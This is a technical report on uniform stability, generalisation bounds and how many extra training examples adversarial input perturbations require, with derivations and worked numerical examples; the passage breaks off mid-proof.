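# Uniform stability and the sample cost of adversarial perturbation in learning algorithms

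## Background: learning from examples when inputs can be perturbed

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule fitted to a finite set of examples will perform on new ones. This depends partly on how sensitive the fitting procedure is to individual examples. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example barely changes the loss of the rule it returns. Stability limits how far the rule's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. The classical theory assumes that nobody has tampered with the new inputs. That assumption fails under an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change to an input, often invisible to a person, that someone has chosen to make the model err. Researchers have found such changes for image classifiers, voice recognition and question answering, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues recount in *Adversarially Robust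 Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). A model that has to withstand these perturbations may need more training examples than one that does not, and the number of extra examples is called the sample cost of the perturbation.

### One classifier and its errors

A training sample consists of $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. Each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and its label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A linear classifier has a weight vector $w$ and predicts the sign of the inner product $\langle w, x\rangle$. The margin, $y\langle w, x\rangle$, is positive exactly when the prediction is right. One way to learn $w$ is to average the inputs multiplied by their labels, $\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. This flips the negative examples through the origin and takes the mean of all the resulting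 points.

A loss function $\ell(w; x, y)$ scores one prediction. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods cannot minimize this step function, so training normally uses a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\langle w, x\rangle})$, which falls as the margin grows. The risk $R(w)$ is the expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk is the average loss over the training sample. Only the empirical risk can be computed, because the distribution is unknown. It tends to be lower than the risk, since the algorithm chose $w$ using the same examples.

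The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. Excess risk is the risk of the learned model minus the lowest risk achievable in a comparison class, such as the linear classifiers. A small gap does not imply a small excess risk. For example, a vector $w$ fixed before any data arrive has an average gap of zero but may mislabel half of all inputs. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the smallest $n$ at which some algorithm reaches a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability, such as an excess risk below 1% with probability 95%.

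### Letting the input move

Suppose an adversary may replace each input $x$ by $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ has length at most $r$ in some norm. The permitted points form a ball around $x$, and $r$ is the perturbation radius. The two most common norms in the literature are the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is therefore a cube.

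How much a given radius lets an adversary change an input depends on the norm. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 coordinates. If their values are scaled to between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets the adversary shift each coordinate by up to about 3% of the range. Shifting all of them by the maximum amount gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses an $\ell_2$ radius of 128/255, or about 0.5, on the same images.

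The adversarial loss is the largest loss over the ball:

$$\ell_r(w; x, y) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ell(w; x + \delta, y).$$

For the linear classifier, this maximum has a closed form. The largest reduction the adversary can make to the margin $y\langle w, x\rangle$ is $r\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. This is the $\ell_2$ norm of $w$ against an $\ell_2$ adversary, and the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute weights) against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary. The classifier labels $x$ correctly under every permitted perturbation exactly when $y\langle w, x\rangle > r\|w\|_*$.

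Suppose $w = (3, -4)$, $x = (2, 1)$ and $y = +1$, so that the margin is 2, and let $r = 0.3$. The $\ell_2$ adversary can reduce the margin by at most $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$, so the prediction stays correct. The $\ell_\infty$ adversary can reduce it by $0.3 \times 7 = 2.1$ by moving the input to $(1.7, 1.3)$, where the score is $-0.1$ and the prediction is wrong.

Replacing $\ell$ with $\ell_r$ gives the robust version of each quantity above. The robust risk $R_r(w)$ is the expected adversarial loss on a new example, the empirical robust risk is the average adversarial loss over the sample, and the robust generalisation gap is the difference between the two risks. A robust empirical risk minimiser is a rule that returns a hypothesis with the lowest empirical robust risk. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats this minimiser as the idealised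 form of how practitioners train robust networks.

### Adversarial training and its attack

Neural networks offer no closed form for the maximum, so practitioners search for it. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their training method. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ adversary repeats this loop:

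1. Take a batch of training examples and start each perturbation $\delta$ at a random point of the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every coordinate of $\delta$ by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any coordinate that has left the interval from $-r$ to $r$ (this is the projection), and return to step 2 a set number of times.
4. Update the network's parameters by an ordinary gradient step on the loss at the perturbed inputs.

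On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran 7 PGD steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on the scale where pixel values go up to 255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they ran 40 steps of size 0.01 with a radius of 0.3, on the 0-to-1 scale. Step 4 needs justification because the worst perturbation shifts as the parameters change. Danskin's theorem shows that, for continuously differentiable losses, the gradient at the exact worst-case input gives a descent direction for the adversarial loss. But common networks have kinks that violate this assumption, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. For real networks, Mądry and colleagues offer only the observation that the adversarial loss on the training data fell steadily.

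For a linear classifier, PGD finds the worst perturbation given enough steps, because the sign of the gradient never changes and every step moves toward the same corner of the cube. For a neural network, it gives only a lower bound on the adversarial loss. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of test images correctly against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack at the same radius. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and a single start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though it cannot rule out an isolated perturbation that raises the loss far more. A published robust error is normally measured against a named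 attack, so the true robust error is at least as high.

A characteristic failure of adversarial training is that, from some point on, the robust test error rises while the robust training error still falls. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, the test error usually keeps improving, or at least does not get worse, while the network continues to fit its training data. Robust overfitting refers to how the errors change during training, so a network can have a large robust generalisation gap without it if its robust test error levels off at a high value.

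### Two perturbations that are easy to confuse

Stability theory also involves perturbation, but of the training sample. The perturbation replaces exactly one of the $n$ examples with any other point in the data space, however far from the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, defines uniform stability as a bound on the resulting change in loss that holds for every such pair of samples and every test point. The replacement is a thought experiment used to study the algorithm, and no attacker carries it out.

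The adversary acts only at test time. In the set-up of *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019), it receives a test example, moves it within the permitted neighbourhood and passes it to the trained classifier. It may move every test input, but none further than $r$. A separate literature on poisoning covers attackers who corrupt the training data. Adversarial training also uses perturbed inputs, but the learner generates these itself to prepare for the test-time adversary.

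Under the averaging rule, if all inputs have Euclidean length at most $B$, replacing one training example moves $\hat w$ by at most $2B/n$, which vanishes as the sample grows. An adversary who perturbs an input can reduce the margin by $r\|\hat w\|_*$, and this reduction does not vanish with more data. The radius $r$ enters the stability calculation when we measure how much the *adversarial* loss changes after one training example is replaced. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) derives such a bound for decentralised training under convex losses, with two separate sources of generalisation error, the perturbation radius and the accumulated step sizes of the training run.

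### What a sample cost can mean

The sample cost at radius $r$ is the number of extra examples needed to achieve the same accuracy against the adversary as at radius 0. It can be expressed as a difference or a ratio. If 1,000 examples are enough without an adversary and 4,000 are needed with one, the sample cost is 3,000 examples, or a factor of four. A claim that more examples are "needed" can rest on three quite different kinds of evidence, and Schmidt and colleagues provide all three in one paper.

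They study two classes that form Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with parameters such that a single example is enough for a standard classification error of 1%. Against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary whose radius $r$ lies between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$, they prove that the averaging rule reaches a robust error of 1% once $n$ exceeds a constant times $r^2\sqrt d$, which gives an upper bound on the sample size needed. They also prove a lower bound. With fewer than a constant times $r^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm does appreciably better than guessing, on average over a random choice of the cloud centres. In experiments with networks trained on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a large collection of house-number photographs, they found that a given robust accuracy took many more images than the same standard accuracy.

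An upper bound alone does not show that an adversary increases the number of examples needed. Suppose one theorem guarantees some accuracy from 1,000 examples without an adversary, and another guarantees the same accuracy from 5,000 with one. The fivefold difference may come from the proofs rather than the learning problem. For example, in worst-case learning of classes with finite VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way), the best known upper bound, from 2019, could grow exponentially with that dimension. In 2026, better algorithms and proofs for the same problem removed this apparent effect of the adversary by making the bound linear in the dimension. Montasser did this for the case where some member of the class has zero robust risk, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, did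 it for both that case and the general one.

Lower bounds are firmer under their assumptions. The one from Schmidt and colleagues holds for every algorithm, but only for a specific family of distributions. Sample sizes measured in experiments come from real images and real networks, but they depend on the architecture, training method and attack. If one network fails when trained on 50,000 images, another method might still succeed with the same number.

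### The best achievable risk rises with the radius

The definition also leaves open what "the same accuracy" means. It could mean the same robust risk, or the same excess risk over the best classifier available at that radius. These two criteria differ because the best achievable robust risk depends on $r$. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so no classifier's adversarial loss can fall as $r$ grows, and therefore the minimum over all classifiers can't fall either.

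Gaussian clouds make the size of the effect visible. Let the two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, equal probability and unit variance in every direction. The margin of a linear classifier is then a normal variable with mean $\langle w, \mu\rangle$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$, and the adversary subtracts $r\|w\|_*$. The robust error is therefore

$$\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w, \mu\rangle - r\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

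where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the formula for general covariances and norms. Against an $\ell_2$ adversary the best choice is to point $w$ along $\mu$, which leaves an error of $\bar\Phi(\|\mu\|_2 - r)$ as long as $r$ does not exceed $\|\mu\|_2$. With $\|\mu\|_2 = 3$ the lowest robust risk is 0.13% at $r = 0$, 2.3% at $r = 1$, 16% at $r = 2$ and 50% at $r = 3$. Bhagoji and colleagues had already proved that no classifier of any shape beats the best linear one in this model, so a neural network would face the same floor.

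The best robust risk also depends on how the signal is spread over the coordinates. In an example from Dan and colleagues, two problems have means of the same Euclidean length, 6, and are equally easy without an adversary. Both face an $\ell_\infty$ adversary of radius $6/\sqrt d$. In the first problem, every coordinate of the mean equals $6/\sqrt d$, so the adversary can move both class means to the origin, and the best robust risk is one half. In the second, only one coordinate of the mean is nonzero, and the best robust risk drops below one in ten million in high dimension.

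None of this requires Gaussian data. If an example of one class lies within distance $2r$ of an example of the other, the adversary can move both to the same point, and every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues derive an exact formula for the lowest possible robust error in two-class problems by matching up such pairs as fully as possible. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also proves that there is an irreducible robust error and that it exceeds the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach on unperturbed inputs. When Bhagoji and colleagues computed the minimum robust error for pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images under $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarially trained networks had higher robust error than this minimum, and the gap widened as the radius grew.

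Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, in the worst case over distributions, coming close to the lowest robust risk in a class takes no more examples than the corresponding task without an adversary, up to a constant factor. This does not guarantee a low robust risk, because the comparison is with the best member of the class at the same perturbation radius. In the Gaussian example with $r = 2$, a learner could match that benchmark exactly and still misclassify 16 inputs in every 100, while the best classifier without an adversary would misclassify about one in 700.

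## Uniform stability and why it bounds the generalisation gap

A learner can compute its loss only on the training sample, so any guarantee about new data needs a bound on the generalisation gap. The classical approach bounds the gap for every hypothesis the algorithm might return, which requires some measure of the size of the hypothesis class. Stability theory instead measures how much the algorithm's output depends on any one training example, whatever the size of the class. The idea goes back to work on nearest-neighbour rules in the 1970s. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, gave it the strict form that most later bounds use.

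### The definition

Let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be a training sample with $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and let $S^i$ be the same sample with $z_i$ replaced by another example $z_i'$. A deterministic algorithm $A$ turns $S$ into a model $A(S)$. It is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if

$$|\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S^i); z)| \le \beta$$

for every sample $S$, every position $i$, every replacement $z_i'$ and every test point $z$. Improbable data sets count as much as typical ones. The constant usually depends on $n$, and the definition is useful when $\beta$ falls as $n$ grows.

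Many training methods make random choices, such as the order in which they visit the examples, so two runs on the same sample give different models. The definition of uniform stability for them compares expected losses, averaged over these choices. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point out that a bound derived from this version applies to the average gap over those choices. They add that bounding the gap of a single run requires showing that the algorithm is stable for nearly all of the random choices.

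Bousquet and Elisseeff defined stability by removing a training example, whereas most later authors replace one. By the triangle inequality, replacing an example changes the loss by at most twice the bound for removing one, so constants in different papers can differ by a factor of two. This report uses $\beta$ for the replacement bound.

If inputs have length at most $B$, replacing one training example moves the averaging rule's $\hat w$ by at most $2B/n$. The logistic loss changes by at most $B$ per unit change in $w$, so $\beta \le 2B^2/n$. Under the zero-one loss, the same rule has $\beta = 1$, because even a small rotation of $\hat w$ flips the label of some input near the decision boundary. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that under this loss $\beta$ is either 0 or 1 for every deterministic classifier, and it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same function.

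Their remedy is a ramp-shaped loss, which equals 1 for a negative margin and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen width. The ramp never lies below the zero-one loss, so an upper bound on its risk also bounds the error rate. The same loss works against an adversary when the worst-case margin $y\langle w, x\rangle - r\|w\|_*$ replaces the ordinary one.

### Other notions with similar names

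Argument stability is the distance between the parameters learned from $S$ and from $S^i$. This distance times the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss is an upper bound on $\beta$, and the usual proofs for regularised learning and gradient descent use this bound. A small $\beta$ does not imply that the parameters are close, because two neural networks with the same hidden units in a different order make identical predictions, though their parameters may be far apart.

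On-average stability replaces the worst case with an expectation. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) draw the sample and the replacements from the data distribution and average the change in loss at the replacement point. An algorithm can therefore be stable on average under one distribution but not under another.

Leave-one-out stability concerns the removal of one training example. The standard case is the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels an input by a vote among the $k$ closest training examples. Removing an example can change the prediction at a new input only if that example was among the $k$ nearest, which has probability at most $k/n$. With $k = 1$ and 10,000 examples, this probability is 1 in 10,000, but the uniform constant is still $\beta = 1$ because replacing the single nearest neighbour can change the label.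 Leave-one-out stability controls the distance between the risk and the leave-one-out error, in which each example is scored by a model trained on the others. It gives little information about the training error of the one-neighbour rule, which is zero however noisy the labels are.

A fourth notion is called robustness, which invites confusion with adversarial robustness. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call an algorithm robust if one can divide the data space into $K$ cells so that the trained model's loss at a training example differs by at most $\epsilon(S)$ from its loss at any other point in the same cell. Uniform stability instead fixes the test point and changes the training set. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) summarises the resulting bound on the gap as scaling with $\epsilon(S) + \sqrt{K/n}$.

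This condition resembles adversarial robustness, except that the cells are fixed in advance and are not balls around each input. In high dimension, the number of cells can be enormous. Cutting each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image into two intervals produces $2^{3072}$ cells, which makes $\sqrt{K/n}$ useless unless the data occupy very few of them and the analysis exploits this. Xu and Mannor prove that a weakened form of their condition is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. The full condition is not necessary. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that an algorithm without it may still produce a model that generalises well. From here on, "robust" refers only to the adversarial loss.

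### Swapping one example

The basic theorem is that a $\beta$-uniformly stable algorithm has an expected generalisation gap of at most $\beta$. The proof takes four steps, in which $\hat R$ denotes the empirical risk.

1. Draw the sample $S$ and, independently, a fresh example $z_i'$ for each position $i$. The model $A(S)$ does not depend on $z_i'$, so its expected loss there is its expected risk: $\mathbb E\,\ell(A(S); z_i') = \mathbb E\,R(A(S))$.
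2. The examples $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging their names leaves every expectation unchanged. The exchange turns $S$ into $S^i$, and hence $\mathbb E\,\ell(A(S); z_i) = \mathbb E\,\ell(A(S^i); z_i')$.
3. Average the second identity over all $i$. Its left side becomes the expected empirical risk, and subtracting it from the expected risk gives

$$\mathbb E\,[R(A(S)) - \hat R(A(S))] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E\,[\ell(A(S); z_i') - \ell(A(S^i); z_i')].$$

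4. Each term on the right compares models trained on samples that differ in one example, at the same test point. Uniform stability limits each term to $\beta$ in absolute value, so the average is at most $\beta$ too.

Step 3 is an exact identity, and on-average stability bounds the absolute value of its right side. Bounding the expected gap therefore doesn't require stability in the worst case over data sets. The worst case matters for bounds that hold with high probability.

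The proof assumes only that the loss is a function of the model and one example and has a finite expectation, so the loss need not be convex or smooth. The adversarial loss $\ell_r(w; x, y)$ is also a function of the model and one example, since it takes the maximum over perturbations of that example. The expected robust generalisation gap is therefore at most the uniform stability constant measured in the adversarial loss. The same argument applies to the loss under a fixed PGD attack, but the bound then covers only that attack.

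How does this constant compare with the ordinary one? The difference between two maxima is at most the largest difference between the functions, so

$$|\ell_r(w; x, y) - \ell_r(w'; x, y)| \le \max_{\|\delta\|\le r} |\ell(w; x+\delta, y) - \ell(w'; x+\delta, y)|.$$

Uniform stability already covers every test point. If it covers the perturbed inputs too, a deterministic algorithm has the same $\beta$ for the adversarial loss as for the ordinary loss, whatever the radius. (For a randomised algorithm this shortcut can fail. The adversary picks the perturbation after seeing the model, and the expected maximum can exceed the maximum of the expectations.)

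The radius affects the stability constant in two other ways. First, perturbed inputs can have larger norms than clean ones, so for the averaging rule and an $\ell_2$ adversary the constant rises from $2B^2/n$ to $2B(B+r)/n$, a 50% increase when $B = 1$ and $r = 0.5$. Second, minimising $\ell_r$ instead of $\ell$ gives a different algorithm with its own $\beta$, and the maximum inside $\ell_r$ can make that algorithm less stable. Ordinary training may have the smaller robust gap and still be useless against an adversary, if its robust risk is high on both the training data and new data.

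### From the average sample to nearly every sample

A small expected gap does not rule out large gaps on particular samples, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. Someone who trains only once wants a bound that fails with probability at most a small $q$. From here on, suppose the loss lies between 0 and $M$.

Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained such a bound by asking how much the gap itself can change when one example changes. The risk moves by at most $\beta$. The empirical risk moves by at most $\beta + M/n$, since the losses at the other examples move by at most $\beta$ each and the replaced term contributes at most $M/n$. The gap therefore moves by at most $2\beta + M/n$. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of $n$ independent variables that moves by at most $c$ when one of them changes will exceed its mean by more than $c\sqrt{n\ln(1/q)/2}$ with probability at most $q$. With probability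 at least $1-q$, then,

$$R - \hat R \le \beta + \left(2\beta + \frac Mn\right)\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/q)}{2}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt n$ that multiplies $\beta$ is a problem when $\beta$ shrinks slowly. If $\beta$ is of order $1/n$, the product is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the same order as the error in estimating the risk of a fixed model from $n$ examples. But if $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$, the product is a constant, and more data do not improve the bound. This case is common. In regularised convex learning and gradient descent, greater stability worsens the fit, and Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, note that both achieve their best expected loss when $\beta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

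With $n = 10{,}000$, $\beta = 0.01$, losses between 0 and 1, and $q = 0.05$, the expected gap is at most 0.01. The 2002 bound is 2.5 (or 4.9 with the constants Bousquet and Elisseeff published), which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. With a billion examples and $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$, the bound would still be about 2.4.

The 2018 paper by Feldman and Vondrak made the first improvement, using a method from differential privacy, the theory of data analysis that reveals little about any individual record. They imagine running the algorithm on many independent data sets and selecting a run whose gap is close to the largest. If the selection rule is stable, the selected run must have a small expected gap, so very large gaps must be rare. This gives a bound of $8\sqrt{(2\beta + 1/n)\ln(8/q)}$. In the example the bound is 2.6, which is still uninformative at this sample size, but it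 shrinks as $n$ grows. The same paper also bounds the expected squared gap by $16\beta^2 + 2/n$. Combined with Chebyshev's inequality, this limits the gap to 0.19 with probability 95%, and it is the only one of these results that is informative at 10,000 examples. However, this limit grows as $1/\sqrt q$, so it is weak at high confidence, reaching 1.3 at $q = 0.001$.

In 2019 Feldman and Vondrák reduced the dependence on $\beta$ to $\beta\log n\log(n/q)$, plus a sampling term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/q)/n}$. Their proof bounds the gap on the full sample through gaps on smaller subsamples and repeats this over about $\log n$ levels, which produces the $\log n$ factor. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the argument and reduced the stability term to $\beta\log n\log(1/q)$. They also explained why the 2002 proof gives such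 a loose bound. The gap is an average of $n$ contributions, one per example, and the 2002 proof would give the same bound if they were all copies of a single random variable, even though stability makes them only weakly correlated.

The remaining $\log n$ went in August 2026, in a preprint. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, prove that with probability at least $1-q$

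$$|R - \hat R| \le e\left[33\,\beta\ln\frac{e^2}{q} + M\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{e^2}{q}}\right].$$

The table puts the bounds side by side for the example, with the logarithms in $q$ left out of the last column.

| Result | Value at $n = 10{,}000$, $\beta = 0.01$, $q = 0.05$ | Rate when $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | 2.5 (4.9 as published) | constant |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018, high probability | 2.6 | $n^{-1/4}$ |
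| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018, squared gap | 0.19 | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | 1.1 times an unspecified constant | $n^{-1/2}\log^2 n$ |
| Bousquet and colleagues | 39 | $n^{-1/2}\log n$ |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | 4.6 | $n^{-1/2}$ |

Improved rates have clearly not led to better numerical guarantees, at least at this sample size. With $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ and $q = 0.05$, the 2026 bound drops below 1 at about 209,000 examples, and the 2018 high-probability bound does so at about 420,000. When $\beta = 1/n$, the oldest bound is still the best of those with explicit constants. At 10,000 examples, its published form gives 0.06, compared with 0.13 for the 2026 bound.

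### What no better proof could remove

In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020), Liu and Lu constructed stable algorithms whose gap is of order $\beta + M/\sqrt n$ with constant probability, so a cleverer argument using the same information could not improve the bound much. Their result left open whether $\beta$ has to be multiplied by $\log(1/q)$ at high confidence.

A second preprint of August 2026, *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026), answers yes. For every sufficiently large $n$ and every $\beta$ up to $M$, it constructs a single regression problem and a deterministic $\beta$-stable learner. For all $q$ from $1/e$ down to a level exponentially small in $n$, the learner's gap is, with probability at least $q$, at least a constant times $\beta\log(1/q) + M\sqrt{\log(1/q)/n}$, capped at $M$. The learner checks an enormous number of random binary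 features and reacts only when one of them takes the same value unusually often in the sample. Each feature has an effect small enough to keep the learner stable, but there are so many that one occasionally stands out by chance, and the learner then fits that chance pattern.

No one would use such a learner, and the number of features is typically exponential in $n$. But the construction shows that proving a value of $\beta$ for some optimiser and then applying a general theorem that uses only $\beta$, $M$ and $n$ cannot improve on the 2026 upper bound except in its constants. A better guarantee has to use some other property of the algorithm or the data.

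*Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate $\tilde{O}(1/n^2)$* (2024) shows how extra assumptions can give a faster rate. It bounds the difference between the gradients of the risk and the empirical risk. Part of this bound shrinks with the gradient noise at the best parameters, and part with the distance between those parameters and the learned ones. When both are small, the gradient difference can be of order $1/n$ up to logarithms. If the excess risk is at most a constant times the squared gradient, it can then be of order $1/n^2$. But the argument uses gradients that vary smoothly with the parameters. Against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, the adversarial loss of a linear classifier contains the term $r\|w\|_1$, which has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero, so the fast rate does not automatically carry over.

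### From a stability rate to a sample size

To turn a gap into a statement about accuracy, compare $A(S)$ with the best hypothesis $h^*$ in the class. The expected empirical risk of $h^*$ equals its risk, because $h^*$ does not depend on the sample. It follows that

$$\mathbb E\,R(A(S)) - R(h^*) \le \beta + \mathbb E\,[\hat R(A(S)) - \hat R(h^*)].$$

The last term accounts for imperfect fitting. It is at most zero for an algorithm that minimises the empirical risk exactly, and usually positive for one that trades some fit for stability. The same inequality holds when every loss is replaced by its adversarial version and $h^*$ is the hypothesis with the lowest robust risk.

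If $\beta = C/n$, the bound guarantees an expected gap of at most $\varepsilon$ with $C/\varepsilon$ examples. If $\beta = C/\sqrt n$, it requires $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples. If training against an adversary doubles $C$, the sufficient sample size therefore doubles in the first case and quadruples in the second. If part of $\beta$ does not fall with $n$, no sample size brings the bound below that part.

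Requiring high confidence greatly increases the number of examples needed for a guarantee. For a gap of at most 0.05 with $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$, 400 examples are enough on average. To guarantee the same gap with probability 95%, the squared-gap bound requires 144,000 examples, or 528,000 with $\beta = 2/\sqrt n$. Estimating the risk of one fixed model with the same precision and probability takes only about 600. Most of the difference between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of examples comes from the constants in the proofs, and Liu and Lu's lower bound gives no reason to think that a stable learner needs so many. The factor of 3.7 between 528,000 and 144,000 likewise compares the guarantees, not the numbers of examples actually needed.

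### Where the condition is too strict

An algorithm that fits every consistent training set perfectly has $\beta = 1$ under the zero-one loss. If we replace $(x, +1)$ in a sample with $(x, -1)$, the trained model's label for $x$ changes from positive to negative, so the loss at $(x, +1)$ rises from 0 to 1. Large neural networks can often fit their training data perfectly, and an adversarially trained network comes close when its robust training error approaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large non-convex models. Bousquet and colleagues suggest that one might compare the risk of such models with their leave-one-out error and exclude training points from the stability condition, but they add that useful stability results for realistic algorithms of this kind would take more work.

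An algorithm can fail the condition and still generalise. Suppose all positive inputs lie in one tight cluster and all negative inputs in another, far away, with equal probability. The one-nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors once the sample includes a point from each cluster, and the probability that it doesn't is $2^{1-n}$. For $n = 50$, the rule's generalisation gap is practically zero. But $\beta$ is still 1, because it is a worst case over all samples, including the very unlikely ones with a single positive example. Replacing that example with a negative one turns every positive prediction negative.

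An algorithm can have a small $\beta$ and still have a high risk. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same classifier has $\beta = 0$, however poor that classifier is. Stability helps learning only when the algorithm also fits the data reasonably well, and these two properties together characterise what is learnable.

### Stability and learnability

A problem is learnable if some learning rule's expected excess risk goes to zero as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every distribution. In binary classification, this is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. The empirical risks of all hypotheses then converge to their true risks simultaneously (uniform convergence), so minimising the empirical risk works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that, for general losses, a problem can be learnable even when uniform convergence fails and minimising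 the empirical risk does not work.

Their counterexample is a convex problem. The learner picks a vector $h$ of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions. Each example reveals each coordinate independently with probability one half, and the loss is the length of $h$ restricted to the revealed coordinates. The best choice is $h = 0$, which has zero loss. If $d$ exceeds $2^n$, as with 10 examples and 1,025 coordinates, the probability that at least one coordinate stays hidden in all $n$ examples is more than 0.63. The unit vector along a hidden coordinate has an empirical risk of 0, so it is an empirical risk minimiser, but its true risk is one half. In infinitely many dimensions this happens at every sample size. Adding a small multiple of $\|h\|^2$ to the empirical risk fixes the problem by making the minimiser stable, even though uniform convergence still fails.

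The general theorem is that a problem is learnable if and only if there is a stable rule whose empirical risk approaches the lowest possible as $n$ grows. Stability here averages over which example changes, so it is weaker than uniform stability. It is easy to achieve on its own, because any learner becomes stable in this sense if it trains on only the first $\sqrt n$ examples. Replacing one of the others then has no effect, and the average change is at most $M/\sqrt n$. The theorem is substantial because it guarantees that every learnable problem has a rule that is both stable and close to minimising the empirical risk.

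The setting allows any bounded loss of a hypothesis and an example, so it includes the adversarial loss, provided that the rule returns a member of the class. (Some work on robust learning with finite VC dimension drops that restriction and relies on leave-one-out arguments.) But the equivalence only guarantees that a suitable rule exists, so finding how $\beta$ depends on the perturbation radius requires choosing an algorithm and calculating $\beta$ for it.

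## Regularised convex learning: a cost that can be written down

When a learner minimises a convex loss plus a penalty on the weights, $\beta$ has a one-line formula that depends on the perturbation radius through a single constant. The algorithm returns the weight vector $w$ that minimises the average training loss plus $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, where $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalised logistic regression and the support vector machine both have this form, with the support vector machine using the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - m)$ of the margin $m$. Bousquet and Elisseeff derived stability bounds for this family and applied them to support vector machines.

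### Why the penalty makes the minimiser stable

Suppose that for every example $z$ the loss $\ell(w; z)$ is convex in $w$ and changes by at most $L\|w - w'\|_2$ between any two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$. Let $F_S(w)$ be the average loss on the sample $S$ plus $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$, and let $w_S$ be its minimiser. As before, $S^i$ is the sample with $z_i$ replaced by $z_i'$. Let $\Delta = \|w_{S^i} - w_S\|_2$.

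1. The squared norm curves upward. At a fraction $t$ of the way from $w_S$ to another vector $v$, the objective $F_S$ therefore lies below the straight line between its end values by at least $\lambda t(1-t)\|v - w_S\|_2^2$. It cannot lie below its minimum, so $F_S(w_S) \le (1-t)F_S(w_S) + tF_S(v) - \lambda t(1-t)\|v - w_S\|_2^2$. Rearranging, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ go to zero gives $F_S(v) - F_S(w_S) \ge \lambda\|v - w_S\|_2^2$.
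2. Take $v = w_{S^i}$. The objectives for the two samples differ only in the replaced example, so

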